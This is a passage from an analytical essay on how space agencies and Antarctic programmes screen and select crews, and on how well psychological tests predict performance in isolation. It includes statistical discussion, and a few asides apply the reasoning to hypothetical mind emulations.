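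Some people inside and outside the agency had already argued for regular checks. A study NASA commissioned in 1998 recommended a psychological evaluation as part of every astronaut's annual physical. Santy told TIME that NASA "was not interested" because it thought flight surgeons would notice any problems.

Flight surgeons had noticed nothing unusual about Nowak. The Johnson reviewers questioned the surgeons from her flight, read her medical records and interviewed people who had worked closely with her. Some remembered that she had been rude at a public event in October 2006, or disappointed in December when a colleague got a place on a flight instead of her. But nobody recalled a sign that should have alerted them, and the reviewers concluded that nothing could have predicted the events.

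The agency had an obvious interest in its internal review reaching that conclusion, but Nowak's diagnoses give it some support. According to Scientific American, those made after her arrest included major depression and brief psychotic disorder, which by definition lasts less than a month per episode. If the second diagnosis was right, a psychiatrist who saw her at Christmas might have found no psychosis, and one who saw her in 1996 would have been even less likely to find it.

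The external committee agreed, writing in NASA's *Report to the Administrator* (2007) that neither initial screening nor repeated evaluation could predict an "act of passion", though evaluations could identify people at higher risk and allow doctors to help them early. The rarity of such acts supports the committee's view. Nowak was the first astronaut known to have faced a felony charge, according to the Los Angeles Times. If doctors had screened 300 astronauts for such behaviour using a test with 95 per cent specificity, each round would have produced about 15 false alarms in the search for one person.

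The committee also found that psychiatric disqualification, the purpose of the first phase, was "an extraordinarily rare event", although Santy and Faulk had found diagnoses in about 8 per cent of applicants. Most of those diagnoses were not disqualifying, which justifies some of the difference. For the second phase, NASA collected psychological test results meant for selecting in, but used them rarely and inconsistently, so this phase often had little influence.

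Supervision at work did not make up for the lack of repeated examinations either. The head of the Astronaut Office was supposed to write more than 100 appraisals a year, and astronauts often went years without one. Colleagues knew about risky behaviour but feared ostracism if they reported it. Some flight surgeons told the committee that managers had disregarded their advice about serious medical or behavioural problems, which made the surgeons less likely to report concerns again.

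Nowak's selection interview was more than ten years old when she was arrested. An emulation running at a speed-up of 100 would live through ten subjective years within about five weeks of the first copy starting, so, by inference, a psychiatric examination of its template could be just as out of date by then.

### What changed, and what NASA still could not measure

In March 2009 NASA introduced an annual behavioural examination for all astronauts, whether or not they had a flight coming up. A psychiatrist must use it to decide whether the astronaut is qualified to fly. NASA also began asking astronauts to acknowledge in writing that they must report any care they receive elsewhere. The acknowledgement makes the duty clear, but it does not give astronauts who fear being grounded a reason to report that care.

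In 2008, NASA convened eight outside experts to advise on astronaut selection. They recommended, among other things, that two behavioural specialists interview and rate each applicant, and that a psychologist join the selection board's interviews and final deliberations. NASA adopted these changes for the class it hired in May 2009. The Inspector General's auditors confirmed that NASA had made most of the reforms, but did not test whether they worked.

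Testing this would have required records of how astronauts performed, and NASA had kept few. Santy had already complained about this in *Choosing the Right Stuff*, her 1994 book on astronaut selection, writing that in thirty years of flight researchers had learned a great deal about the body in space but had collected no objective data about the mind. In 2007 the committee asked for the methods, criteria and comparison data behind the psychological tests, and could not establish whether these existed.

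NASA's behavioural staff then assembled the selection ratings of 53 astronauts from 1998, 2000 and 2003 and calculated how they correlated with later performance ratings. They used the data in choosing the 2009 class. When the auditors asked whether the psychological information had helped to choose better astronauts, NASA officials said it was too early to know. An astronaut may take up to eight years after being hired to return from a first long mission.

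## Selecting for suitability by tests, interviews and observation

After doctors and psychiatrists reject the applicants who are ill, a space agency still has far more healthy applicants than jobs. To choose among them, it can give questionnaires, hold interviews, set team exercises, shut people in a chamber and watch them, or call someone who has worked with them. These methods differ mainly in how much of a person's behaviour they cover and how easily the person can fake it.

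### NASA's 2025 class

NASA began recruiting its latest astronaut class in March 2024, according to the space news site collectSPACE (2025). On 22 September 2025, NASA introduced ten astronaut candidates, its title for recruits still in training. More than 8,000 people had applied, according to NASA (2025), so the selection ratio (the share of applicants chosen) was about one in 800.

NASA rejected most applicants on their qualifications and careers, before any psychologist had seen how they behaved around other people. An Astronaut Selection Board reviewed the applications and invited a small group to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. KBR, a contractor whose staff help with the testing, describes groups of 12 arriving every Monday and Thursday for five weeks in spring 2025, or about 120 people. *Astronaut Selection and Potential Risk Management* (Kim, 2024) reports that NASA also invited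 120 people in 2009, out of 3,535 applicants. The share of applicants invited to Houston therefore fell from 3.4 per cent in 2009 to at most 1.5 per cent in 2025.

In the first round, clinic staff gave the applicants physical examinations, including hearing tests, bone scans and laboratory work. Psychologists tested them in groups of 24, and the applicants had one day of psychological and psychiatric interviews. The board also interviewed each applicant, with a psychologist taking part.

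According to NASA's outline of the process, about half of the people it interviews usually return for a second round, which would have left roughly 60 in 2025. These applicants did individual exercises in mock-ups of the space station and team exercises in the Rock Yard, an outdoor training area at Johnson. Fitness specialists also put them through group workouts that exhausted them physically and mentally. Astronauts on the board said this let them see the applicants from a different perspective, probably because tired people have less attention left for making a good impression. The psychologists then had to summarise a lot of data quickly, and the board interviewed everyone again before choosing the ten.

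Six of the ten had graduated from test pilot schools, and six were women. Several had already worked with NASA or close to it. Anna Menon, for example, had worked in mission control and flown on Polaris Dawn, a private mission. Former colleagues could have told the board how she behaved over years rather than days.

The board also had to choose astronauts without knowing exactly what their job would be. Kelley Slack, a psychologist on NASA's selection panel, explained in Live Science's *The Right (Mental) Stuff* that ten years can pass before a new astronaut first flies, by which time the job has probably changed. Her colleague Jamie Barrett described the person they wanted as a "good neighbor" who is easygoing, sociable and resilient. Those traits may stay useful for longer than specific technical skills.

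### The European and Japanese campaigns

The European Space Agency (ESA) cut 22,523 applications to 1,361 in its 2021–22 campaign by screening the written applications, as ESA's *UK astronaut hopefuls reach phase two of selection* reports. A separate vacancy for an astronaut with a disability drew another 257 applicants, 27 of whom advanced.

ESA then gave the shortlisted applicants a day of cognitive, technical, motor coordination and personality tests. Just over 400 went on to a longer psychological assessment in Cologne, according to ESA (2022), and only those who passed it had full medical examinations. Slightly more than 50 people remained for a panel interview and 25 for the final interview, according to Proespacio, a Spanish space industry group. Doing the psychological tests first saves the cost of hundreds of medical examinations, but some people passed months of psychological testing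 and then failed because of a scan.

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) relied more on written examinations. Jiji Press' *宇宙飛行士候補、50人に 第1次選抜終了* (2022) reports that the agency used paperwork and general-knowledge tests to cut 4,127 applicants to 205. Presentations, aptitude tests and tests of operating skill reduced these to 50, six of them women. Ten remained by December 2022, according to collectSPACE (2023).

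JAXA's official outline, *2021 年度 宇宙飛行士候補者 募集要項* (2021), set aside about three weeks to examine the finalists, plus two days for interviews. *Japan’s Space Agency Unveils Moonscape Venue for Astronauts’ Final Exam* (Tarumi) describes one part of the examination, in which three teams drove a rover they had built across an imitation lunar surface. JAXA chose two people, but will recognise them as astronauts only if they do well in about two years of training (JAXA, 2023). The agency can therefore observe them for much longer in training than it did during selection.

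| Campaign | Applied | Left after each stage | Chosen | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2024–25 | more than 8,000 | about 120, then perhaps 60 | 10 | about 1 in 800 |
| ESA, 2021–22 | 22,523 | 1,361, just over 400, just over 50, 25 | 17, including 12 reserves | about 1 in 1,300 |
| JAXA, 2021–23 | 4,127 | 205, 50, 10 | 2 | about 1 in 2,100 |

### Questionnaires and interviews

A personality questionnaire measures how people describe themselves. Applicants might rate how far they agree with "I rarely lose my temper", and a psychologist combines the answers into scores for traits such as emotional stability. Questionnaires are the cheapest method because one person can test a roomful of applicants in a morning, and everyone also answers the same questions. But applicants who want to be selected can easily work out which answers will help them. Tests of memory or coordination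 are harder to fake because applicants have to perform the task, though they can practise beforehand.

Interviewers can also judge suitability with a structured interview, like the one NASA uses in psychiatric screening, and score every applicant's answers on an agreed scale. This takes much more of senior people's time, but it lets them press for details. If an applicant claims to have stayed calm during an engine failure, an interviewer can ask what she said to her co-pilot and what she would now do differently. Applicants who invent stories tend to run out of details, though a fluent talker with a few rehearsed anecdotes may still do better than a more capable person who speaks awkwardly.

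Some interview questions can encourage candidates to give the answer they think selectors want. Roach (2010) recounts in *Packing for Mars* that a NASA psychiatrist asked Mike Mullane, later a shuttle astronaut, what he would like on his gravestone. Mullane said he would like it to say that he had been a loving husband and devoted father. In his memoir, he joked that he would really have sold his wife and children into slavery for a ride into space.

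Agencies keep their tests secret so that candidates can't rehearse. ESA keeps its tasks confidential, and Slack would not describe NASA's field exercises. The need for secrecy is a sign of weakness in a test. A JAXA manager told Roach that interviewers saw a bobbing leg or a failure to make eye contact as a red flag. A candidate who knows this can sit still and make eye contact for an hour, while one who doesn't may fail because of nerves.

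### Team exercises

A team exercise lets assessors watch how people work together instead of relying on applicants' own accounts. Several applicants get a task that none of them can finish alone, such as moving equipment across rough ground with a confusing set of instructions. Assessors note who listens, who takes over, and what happens to the person whose plan fails. The exercise requires a site, equipment and several trained observers to assess a handful of applicants at a time.

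Applicants know what good teamwork looks like, so they may praise each other's ideas and ask the quietest person for an opinion. Keeping that up is harder when the task is difficult and they are tired. A worse problem is that the result depends on who else is in the team. A good leader may look passive next to two domineering people, and a mediocre one may look good in a helpful group. Moving people between teams would reduce this problem, but would take more time.

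### A week in the isolation chamber

In the campaign it opened in 2008, JAXA cut 963 applicants to ten finalists, then isolated the finalists together for a week in a chamber at its Tsukuba centre. Psychiatrists, psychologists and managers watched them on five cameras from a room upstairs. The psychologist Natsuhiko Inoue told Roach that they did this because "it's difficult to be a good man always."

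One task was to fold a thousand paper cranes. Each finalist threaded the cranes onto a string in the order they were made, so assessors could compare the first ten with the last ten and see whether the folding got careless as the deadline approached. Astronauts do a lot of dull, exact work, and a finalist would find it hard to make up for careless folding with charm.

Other tests were hidden. The staff delivered lunch an hour late to see who got annoyed, and JAXA's chief medical officer, Shoichi Tachibana, had thought about disabling the toilet. After meals, a photographer took pictures of each person's dirty dishes for the psychologists. Hidden tests work only if people don't suspect them, and these finalists knew about the cameras. When lunch came, nobody touched the food. Roach thought they were working out whether the first bite would look like leadership or greed. One man wished everyone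 "bon appétit", picked up his chopsticks and waited for someone else to start, and after the meal four people wiped the same table.

The assessors looked for more than good manners. In an earlier test they had eliminated one applicant for showing too much irritation, and another who could not express his irritation and instead let it out passively. Tachibana worried that some Japanese astronauts behaved too well, since suppressed feelings can eventually lead to depression.

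None of the ten candidates showed extreme traits or signs of mental illness during the week, and the experts' opinions of them gradually converged. JAXA chose three. The convergence is mildly encouraging, but the experts watched the same screens together for days and may have talked each other into agreement. Their attention may also have lapsed. Inoue's shift ran from six in the morning until after ten at night, more than 100 hours over the week, and Roach saw one psychiatrist turn to a television talk show during the crane-folding.

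NASA did not use isolation chambers when Roach wrote. Slack said in 2014 that she and her colleagues sometimes envied their foreign partners for using methods that NASA did not allow, but she gave no examples.

### Why a good week says little about month eight

The finalists in Tsukuba knew that their week would end on Sunday and that a career in space depended on how they did. Most people could tolerate a room-mate's humming under those conditions. In the eighth month of an Antarctic winter, a crew member may still be listening to the same humming, but she already has the job and nobody is assessing her patience. She may also be sleeping badly or depressed, as some winterers are, and neither problem would necessarily have started by the first weekend.

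The novelty also wears off. Kim quotes an astronaut's journal from the space station. A third of the way through the stay, the astronaut was writing less because almost everything was the same, and could not see why anyone would want to be there for a year.

Even if people did not change, a week would be too short to reveal anything they did rarely. If outbursts come at random at a rate of *r* per day, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*rt*). Suppose one kind of candidate has a serious outburst about once a month and another about once a year. The short-tempered candidate has a 79 per cent chance of getting through a week without one, and the calm candidate has a 98 per cent chance. If both kinds were equally common among the finalists, a peaceful week would raise the probability that someone was calm only from 50 to 55 per cent. Over nine months, the short-tempered candidate would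 average nine outbursts.

Assessors watch how candidates fold paper cranes and react to late lunches because small signs of impatience are much more common than outbursts, so a week is long enough to count them. They assume that someone who folds carelessly on the sixth day will also be hard to live with in the eighth month of a mission, which is plausible but needs evidence.

A longer test would help, but few applicants could leave their jobs and families for nine months on the chance of being chosen.

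### References from people who were there

Of the common selection methods, only a reference can cover months or years of real behaviour, and it takes little more than a telephone call. The geologist Ralph Harvey runs a programme that collects meteorites in Antarctica, and some of its members apply to be astronauts. Roach reports that NASA once called Harvey about an applicant, said the man would fly a jet for the first time the next day, and asked Harvey to go along as an observer. Harvey said "Absolutely", but he knew the flight would never happen and that NASA wanted to find out how far he trusted the man.

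His quick answer was probably more useful than a letter of praise, but he still recognised the test. Referees may also want to help a friend or get rid of a difficult employee. Applicants can choose referees who like them, so an agency learns more if it also finds its own, especially people who have worked under the applicant.

Antarctic programmes have an unusually good source of references because many of their staff return. In the early 1960s the Australian programme had station leaders rate each man on several traits, describe his strengths and weaknesses, and say whether they would take him on another expedition. When a man applied again, selectors had a report from someone who had lived with him through a winter.

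### How the British and Australians choose

The British Antarctic Survey long did without psychiatric screening. It relied on the judgement of experienced Antarctic staff, who chose expeditioners with the help of interviews and a medical assessment, according to a 2007 source cited in *Who should work in Antarctica?* (Nash, 2022).

Each September, the survey brings more than a hundred recruits to Cambridge for two weeks of training. *Pre-deployment* (Newton, 2026) describes sessions on safety, first aid and sea survival, with further training in teamwork and search and rescue for those who will stay the winter. The recruits also eat, live and dance with their future colleagues. Because they have already been hired, this isn't part of selection, but it means they know some of their colleagues when they arrive.

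Australia's process is more formal and takes up to eight months. Technical experts shortlist applicants from their written applications, and doctors review the shortlisted applicants' medical histories. The remaining applicants have a technical interview, medical and psychological assessments, and a 24-hour stay at an assessment centre. There, a panel watches them in small and large group discussions and judges them on four "personal qualities": work ethic, contribution to the community, respect for authority and rules, and willingness to share duties. Scientists and each station's only doctor are selected through a different route.

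Nash interviewed 22 people from the Australian programme in 2021 and analysed what 17 of them, all with Antarctic experience, thought of selection and station life. They broadly agreed with the official list and wanted colleagues who were flexible, resilient, likeable and able to compromise. One woman thought it was "really hard to teach someone how to not be a dickhead", though most of the job could be taught.

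Several thought the programme chose people who were too alike. One woman who also served on selection panels admitted that she and her fellow assessors had doubts about anyone slightly unusual. Yet on station, she said, the quirky people often held the group together. Another assessor imagined how each applicant would get on with the noisiest and the quietest person on the base, which seems sensible. But she also relied on instinct and on how the applicant would make her feel. She complained too that people who had never been to Antarctica had written the list of qualities.

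Nash argues that vaguely defined qualities leave assessors free to choose people like themselves. At the time, women made up 24 per cent of expeditioners in the Australian programme, 31 per cent in the British and 33 per cent in the American. A male expeditioner suggested that assessors could easily have a white man in mind as the ideal. Nash adds that group discussions may favour extroverts, and that assessors may judge women and people of colour differently from white men for the same behaviour.

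Men and women described a good expeditioner in much the same way, but they described the stations differently. Women called the culture "blokey" and spoke of heavy drinking and sexual harassment, and one called it "predatory". Men rarely said they did not fit in, and one found his station gentler than the mines and building sites he was used to. Both sexes thought stations had less swearing or aggression when more women were there.

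Programmes depend on references, which can miss misconduct that nobody reported. One participant knew a woman whom a man had accosted on station. She did not report it, partly because she thought nobody would believe her and partly because she wanted to go south again. If he applied for another season, his record would be clean. A programme that rehires many of its people gives them a reason to keep quiet about each other, and the harm may fall mostly on those with the least standing.

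The study is limited because its participants volunteered, the interviews were mainly about the organisation's culture, and Nash was an adviser to the Australian programme, which paid for the work. With only seventeen participants, it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Nash also did not test whether more varied crews do better. She cites a review of 120 studies in which similarity among expeditioners was one of the more consistent correlates of performance. This may be because similar people work together more easily, or because majorities give better ratings to people like themselves. The programme has since revised its list of qualities and now has outsiders do some of the assessment to reduce bias.

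### Passengers who buy a seat

Companies that sell spaceflights lose a customer whenever they reject someone. *Astronaut Selection* (Evetts, Healey and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes selection, which picks a few people from many, from screening, which accepts anyone who meets the minimum requirements for a particular flight. American regulators require companies to explain the risks and get a passenger's written consent, but set no detailed medical standards for passengers. A moratorium restricts new rules on passenger safety while companies gather experience.

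On a flight that lasts minutes, the danger is that a passenger panics, ignores an instruction or is slow to leave the cabin in an emergency, so screening doesn't need to predict how they would behave on a mission lasting months. Evetts and colleagues propose short questionnaires and interviews, followed by observation during centrifuge runs and emergency drills. Someone who reacts badly might get more rehearsal or a less demanding flight instead of being refused. The proposal is not common practice, and two of its four authors declare jobs at private companies.

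Russia was stricter with the private visitors it flew to the space station on Soyuz spacecraft. Its doctors examined them comprehensively and applied modified cosmonaut standards, accepting more medical risk than they would for a professional cosmonaut.

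## How well selection predicts performance

The predictive validity of a selection method is the correlation between the scores it gives people and a later measure of their performance, called the criterion. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores account for, so a validity of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent.

To measure how well selection predicts performance in isolated crews, researchers need selection scores from before departure and performance ratings from people who were there, for enough crew members to rule out luck. Few studies have all of this, and most of the correlations they report are about 0.3 or weaker. The usefulness of such a correlation depends on how many people an agency can choose from and whether it needs one good person or a good group.

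### Antarctic winters

The largest study covers 657 American men who spent a winter at one of eight stations between 1963 and 1974. *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, 2000) compared the men's screening questionnaires with three measures of how they fared: ratings by supervisors and crewmates, crewmates' nominations of ideal winter companions, and the men's own reports of depressive symptoms. The men's backgrounds, personalities and social needs, together with conditions at their stations, explained between 9 and 17 per cent of the variance, depending on the measure, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4.

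Military men did better than civilians on more than one measure, as did men low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset easily. Less predictably, so did men who were low in extraversion, wanted little affection from others, or were low in conscientiousness. Only a year earlier, NASA's experts had included conscientiousness in their list of qualities for long missions. In a second paper on the same men, *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, Palinkas and colleagues suggest that men who badly needed order or achievement found the winter frustrating because equipment kept failing and supplies on the station were hard to find. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

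The figure of 9 to 17 per cent probably overstates how well the questionnaires predict performance. Part of it comes from conditions at the stations, which don't depend on whom a panel picks. The second paper also lists 34 measures. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors from these, then calculated how well they worked on the same men whose data had been used to pick them. If all 34 had been useless, one or two would still have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for each outcome by chance. A fairer check would apply the resulting formula to a new group of winterers.

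Palinkas concludes in *On the Ice* that few traits, if any, usefully predict how someone will do in winter. He relies partly on an earlier study of 100 men and 19 women who wintered at McMurdo and the South Pole in 1989. Several measures of personality, coping and social support were related to depressive symptoms measured at the same time. But of the measures taken before departure, only depressive symptoms and satisfaction with social support were related to depression late in the winter, and only the symptoms predicted it independently.

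Palinkas takes this to mean that isolation and confinement influence behaviour more than stable traits do. Ways of coping that work at home may also fail on the ice. Someone who deals with a bad day by going for a long drive or seeing a friend from outside work can do neither at the South Pole, and a questionnaire filled in at home won't show what she will do instead.

Mood may also explain part of the gap. Someone who is miserable in August may describe her crewmates as unhelpful and herself as bad at coping, and her answers would then agree because they come from the same mood. Palinkas and colleagues say that measures taken during the winter also predict performance ratings better, but the comparison they describe in detail is for depression. In any case, a questionnaire from August cannot help a panel that chose the crew the year before, though it might help a station doctor decide whom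 to check on.

Between early and late winter, symptoms such as low mood, irritability and poor sleep increased in 63 per cent of the 657 men and decreased in 28 per cent. The only traits that distinguished the men who improved from those who got worse were a low need to include others or be included, and a low need to show affection.

### Tests that the British selectors never saw

A project with the British Antarctic Survey gave psychological tests a fairer trial. From 1999, it asked applicants to complete nine questionnaires, which went to Bergen in Norway in sealed envelopes (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005, *Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis*). The selection panel chose people as it always had and never saw the scores, so it could not reject anyone for scoring badly. This let the researchers see how low scorers fared as well as high scorers.

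Their early results concern a questionnaire that sorts people into three profiles. People with the "right stuff" are driven and considerate, those with the "wrong stuff" are driven but competitive and insensitive, and those with "no stuff" have little drive. Station commanders had rated 74 people by then. They thought 12 of the 27 with the right stuff had adapted very or exceptionally well, compared with 14 of the 37 with no stuff and two of the ten with the wrong stuff.

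Orre and colleagues saw a tendency for commanders to prefer people with "no stuff", but they were comparing raw counts, 14 people against 12, from groups of different sizes. As shares of each group, the results are 44, 38 and 20 per cent, the order the theory predicts. The groups are far too small for these differences to be much evidence for or against the theory.

The project later reported on 348 applicants. It followed up 177 people whom the survey had selected, and had commanders' reports on 140 of them. The tests and the panel agreed about whom to choose only slightly more often than chance (kappa below 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Exceptionally well-adapted winterers tended to score higher on openness to experience (odds ratio 5.2) and on dealing with stress by managing their emotions (odds ratio 2.7). Poorly rated winterers tended to score higher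 on defensive hostility (odds ratio 4.2).

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If one in eight people with low openness adapted exceptionally well, their odds would be 1 to 7. With an odds ratio of 5.2, people with high openness would have odds of 5.2 to 7, or a chance of about 43 per cent. That would be a very useful test, but the evidence is thin. In the early data, commanders rated 12 per cent of people as exceptional and 15 per cent as poor. If those shares held, the results depend on comparing about 17 exceptional people with 21 poor ones on nine questionnaires. Some large differences would appear by luck, and would shrink in the next group.

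The researchers concluded that adding the tests would improve the odds of choosing good performers and avoiding poor ones. They also found that women succeeded more often than men but were less likely to get a place. Perhaps the panel demanded more of women, so those it chose were better on average. If so, it could have improved its choices without any tests by judging men and women by the same standard.

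### Astronauts and people who stay in bed

Studies of astronauts have to rely on much smaller groups. In the early 1990s, psychologists gave personality questionnaires to serving shuttle astronauts and had colleagues and supervisors rate them. Rose, Helmreich and colleagues report in *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria* that astronauts with both a strong need to achieve and good interpersonal skills were most often among their peers' top five and least often among the bottom five.

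Rose and colleagues (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, analysed data on 65 astronauts and found that agreeableness, low egotism and low impatience were related to effectiveness. The relationships were nonlinear. Impatient astronauts were found at every level of effectiveness, but only the most effective group included very patient ones. A panel that saw this pattern among applicants would have good reason to accept a very patient person, but little reason to reject an impatient one. A single correlation would not show this difference, because it measures only how closely the results follow a straight line.

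The main weakness is that many of these astronauts were already in the job when they took the tests. Colleagues may have judged them partly on the same habits they described in the questionnaires, and years of work at NASA may have changed those habits. The results therefore do not show that scores taken at selection would have predicted performance. The astronauts' experience also came from short shuttle flights, so Rose and colleagues were extrapolating when they argued that these traits would matter more on long ones.

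The ratings seem to have been fairly consistent. Rose and colleagues (1993), in *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness*, compared several ways of collecting them and found that they were reliable and largely agreed. Seniority and a reputation for competence affected who got a flight, but colleagues' ratings of personality and group living did not. If a researcher had used the number of flights to measure performance, being pleasant to live with would have looked irrelevant.

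NASA's selection board does not seem to have chosen by personality either. Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004), in *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, tested 259 finalists between 1989 and 1995 and found no difference in personality scores between the 63 whom NASA chose and the 196 whom it did not. This fits the 2007 committee's finding that NASA rarely used its test results. The study did not measure how well the astronauts later performed, so it can't show whether personality tests predict performance, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against them.

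Applicants' answers are also less trustworthy than those of people with nothing to gain. Sandal, Musson and colleagues (2004) found that a wish to look good distorted scores on four of the five scales in a common personality questionnaire, though the effects were small to moderate. In their second study, of 22 men who had applied for rescue work in the North Sea, those who tried harder to look good did worse on cognitive tests, and their ratings of their own performance differed more from two observers' ratings.

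A recent German study has better ratings of its participants than most studies do, though their job was unusual. Space researchers pay volunteers to lie in bed for weeks with their heads tilted slightly down, which affects the body in some of the same ways as weightlessness. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* (Goerke, Marggraf-Micheel and colleagues, 2024) used data from four such studies, in which volunteers spent 21 to 60 days in bed at a time. Of 400 applicants, 151 reached an interview and 68 took part. At the end, nurses, scientists, kitchen staff and others rated each volunteer on seven qualities, such as perseverance, flexibility and likability. Each group had between 14 and 32 raters, which limited the influence of any one person's opinion.

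Emotional instability correlated at −0.18 to −0.32 with the seven ratings, after the researchers adjusted for applicants' wish to look good. Extraversion went with higher ratings only for fitting in socially (0.30). Empathetic volunteers were less liked (−0.26), although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that sensitive people may have made more demands on the staff. A strong drive to achieve went with lower perseverance (−0.25), perhaps because ambitious people find it hard to do nothing for two months.

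Of the study's 42 correlations, 16 were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about two. This is good evidence that personality mattered somehow, but the 16 are not separate findings, because the seven ratings correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.92. The staff had probably formed one general impression of each volunteer. The volunteers are also a poor model for a crew, because they had single rooms, no work to do and free contact with their families by telephone and internet.

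Emotional stability helps most consistently across these groups, while the value of most other traits depends on the job. A drive to achieve went with better ratings among astronauts but worse ones in bed-rest studies and, in some respects, in Antarctica. Exceptional British winterers were high in openness, while Rose and colleagues list low openness among the traits of effective astronauts. This suggests that someone choosing a mind to emulate would need to know which job the emulation's work resembled before copying the personality profile of a good astronaut or winterer.

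### Why a weak correlation is hard to interpret

Airlines hire only pilots who can see well, so differences in eyesight explain very little about which of their pilots land badly, even though eyesight matters for flying. The same problem, called range restriction, affects every study of people whom an agency has already selected. The candidates with the worst scores never do the job, and those who remain have similar scores, so it is harder to tell how well the scores predict performance.

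The correlation shrinks more when the chosen people's scores are more alike. Suppose a test has a correlation *r* with performance among all applicants, and the spread of scores among the chosen is *u* times the spread among applicants. If the agency chooses only by the test, the correlation among the chosen will be *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). When it takes the top 1 per cent, *u* is about 0.31, and a correlation of 0.30 among applicants falls to 0.10 among the chosen.

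Detecting a weaker correlation also takes more people. The last column of the table shows roughly how many a study needs for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

| Applicants chosen | Spread of scores, compared with applicants | Correlation among those chosen | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.30 | 85 |
| Top half | 60% | 0.19 | 225 |
| Top 10% | 41% | 0.13 | 475 |
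| Top 1% | 31% | 0.10 | 825 |

If NASA had chosen all 359 of its astronaut candidates up to 2017 from the top 1 per cent of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.3, researchers with records on all of them would probably still have concluded that the test did not work.

Real samples are even smaller. Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution*, studied ten Danish soldiers posted to stations in Greenland and described the personality of one whom supervisors had rated excellent. He was calm, agreeable and very conscientious, but one case cannot show that these traits made him good at the job. A correlation of 0.3 among ten people is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. With the bed-rest study's 68 volunteers, the range is still about 0.07 to 0.5.

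Corneliussen and colleagues note that confidentiality makes it hard to publish astronauts' personality and performance data. There are so few astronauts that their coworkers could often identify individuals in the data. Researchers planning a study of delayed communication on the space station also meant to measure personality, but dropped the idea after the astronaut office raised concerns.

Unreliable performance ratings weaken correlations further. At the Antarctic stations Gunderson studied, leaders' rankings and the men's own choices correlated at 0.63. If a single rating has about that reliability, a test that correlates at 0.38 with true performance would correlate at only 0.30 with the rating.

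Even with these corrections in mind, a weak correlation may mean that a test is useless. Range restriction can explain a weak correlation only to the extent that selection narrowed the range of scores. Musson and colleagues found that the people NASA chose scored much like those it turned down, so the board's final choice probably narrowed the range of personalities very little. The British panel barely followed the tests.

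Goerke and colleagues believe that their correlations would have been higher without pre-selection, which removed people with poor social skills or little resistance to stress. They may be right, but the 68 volunteers' scores still varied about as much as the nine-point scale is designed to allow, and their emotional instability scores ranged from the lowest to the highest. Pre-selection may therefore have lowered the correlations only a little, at least for the traits in the study.

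The best remedy is to collect scores without using them to select crew, as the British project did. An agency could also admit a few low scorers on purpose, but it would have to accept some avoidable failures to learn from them, and no agency would agree to that on a voyage to Mars.

### What selection can promise

Suppose that test scores and performance are both normally distributed among applicants, and that an agency takes the top 1 per cent on a test. Those people score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.3, only three-tenths of that advantage carries over to performance, so the agency can expect them to perform about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

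The people the test chooses will still differ in performance nearly as much as the applicants did, because the test leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. Their performance has a standard deviation of about 0.96, compared with 1 for all applicants. The average applicant's performance is about 0.83 of the chosen group's standard deviations below that group's mean, so about 20 per cent of those chosen will perform worse than the average applicant. Only about 3 per cent will perform more than one applicant standard deviation below the applicant average, compared with 16 per cent of applicants.

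| How the agency chooses | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Below the applicant average | More than one standard deviation below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| Top 1%, validity 0.1 | 0.27 | 39% | 10% |
| Top 10 of 120, validity 0.3 | 0.55 | 28% | 5% |
| Top 1%, validity 0.3 | 0.80 | 20% | 3% |
| Top 1%, validity 0.5 | 1.33 | 6% | 0.4% |

The third row is closer to what NASA can do in practice, since its psychologists tested only about 120 of the applicants for its latest class. Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the expected gain from 0.55 to about 0.91 standard deviations, though nobody has shown that a test can reach 0.5 for long isolation. At a validity of 0.3, NASA would have to test about 3,000 people instead of 120 to gain as much.

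When only one person is chosen, selection can improve the odds of good performance but cannot give much assurance of it. If a panel's assessments have a validity of 0.3 and there are a hundred applicants for each place, the person it chooses will probably do better than the average applicant and is unlikely to do very poorly. The panel still cannot be sure that a particular candidate will do well, and about one in five of its choices will do worse than the average applicant. Since all the applicants meet the basic requirements, someone below their average may still do the job adequately.

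Selection predicts a group's average performance more reliably than an individual's, because individual errors partly cancel out. If an agency picks a crew of twelve at random from its applicants, and their performances are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is more than a standard deviation below the applicants' average is 87 per cent. If it picks them from the top 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 31 per cent, and the chance that the crew's average falls below the applicants' average is only about one in 500. Real crew members affect each other, so one very difficult person could do more harm than one would expect from the averages.

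A project that started twelve copies of one person would presumably lose the advantage of numbers, because it would be relying on one choice instead of twelve. Even if a test were as valid for emulations as the best of these tests are for winterers, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that all twelve copies came from someone worse at the job than the average candidate. The project could discover this by testing the copies.

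## Crew composition and documented conflicts

A panel can choose the twelve best candidates and still know nothing about how they will get on. A crew of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve people make 66. If each pair has a 2 per cent chance of falling out badly over a winter, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one such quarrel is 26 per cent in a crew of six and 74 per cent in a crew of twelve. Real pairs are not independent, because one quarrelsome person affects eleven pairs in a crew of twelve. The calculation also ignores an advantage of larger crews, which is that both people have someone else to talk to after a quarrel.

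### Similar backgrounds, different roles

Soviet psychologists tried to test combinations of people directly. In Fyodor Gorbov's "homeostat", each person had to bring a dial to zero, but everyone's controls also moved the other dials, so the group succeeded only if its members adjusted to one another. An hour at such a machine, like a week in an isolation chamber, is probably a poor predictor of how a crew will get along over a whole winter.

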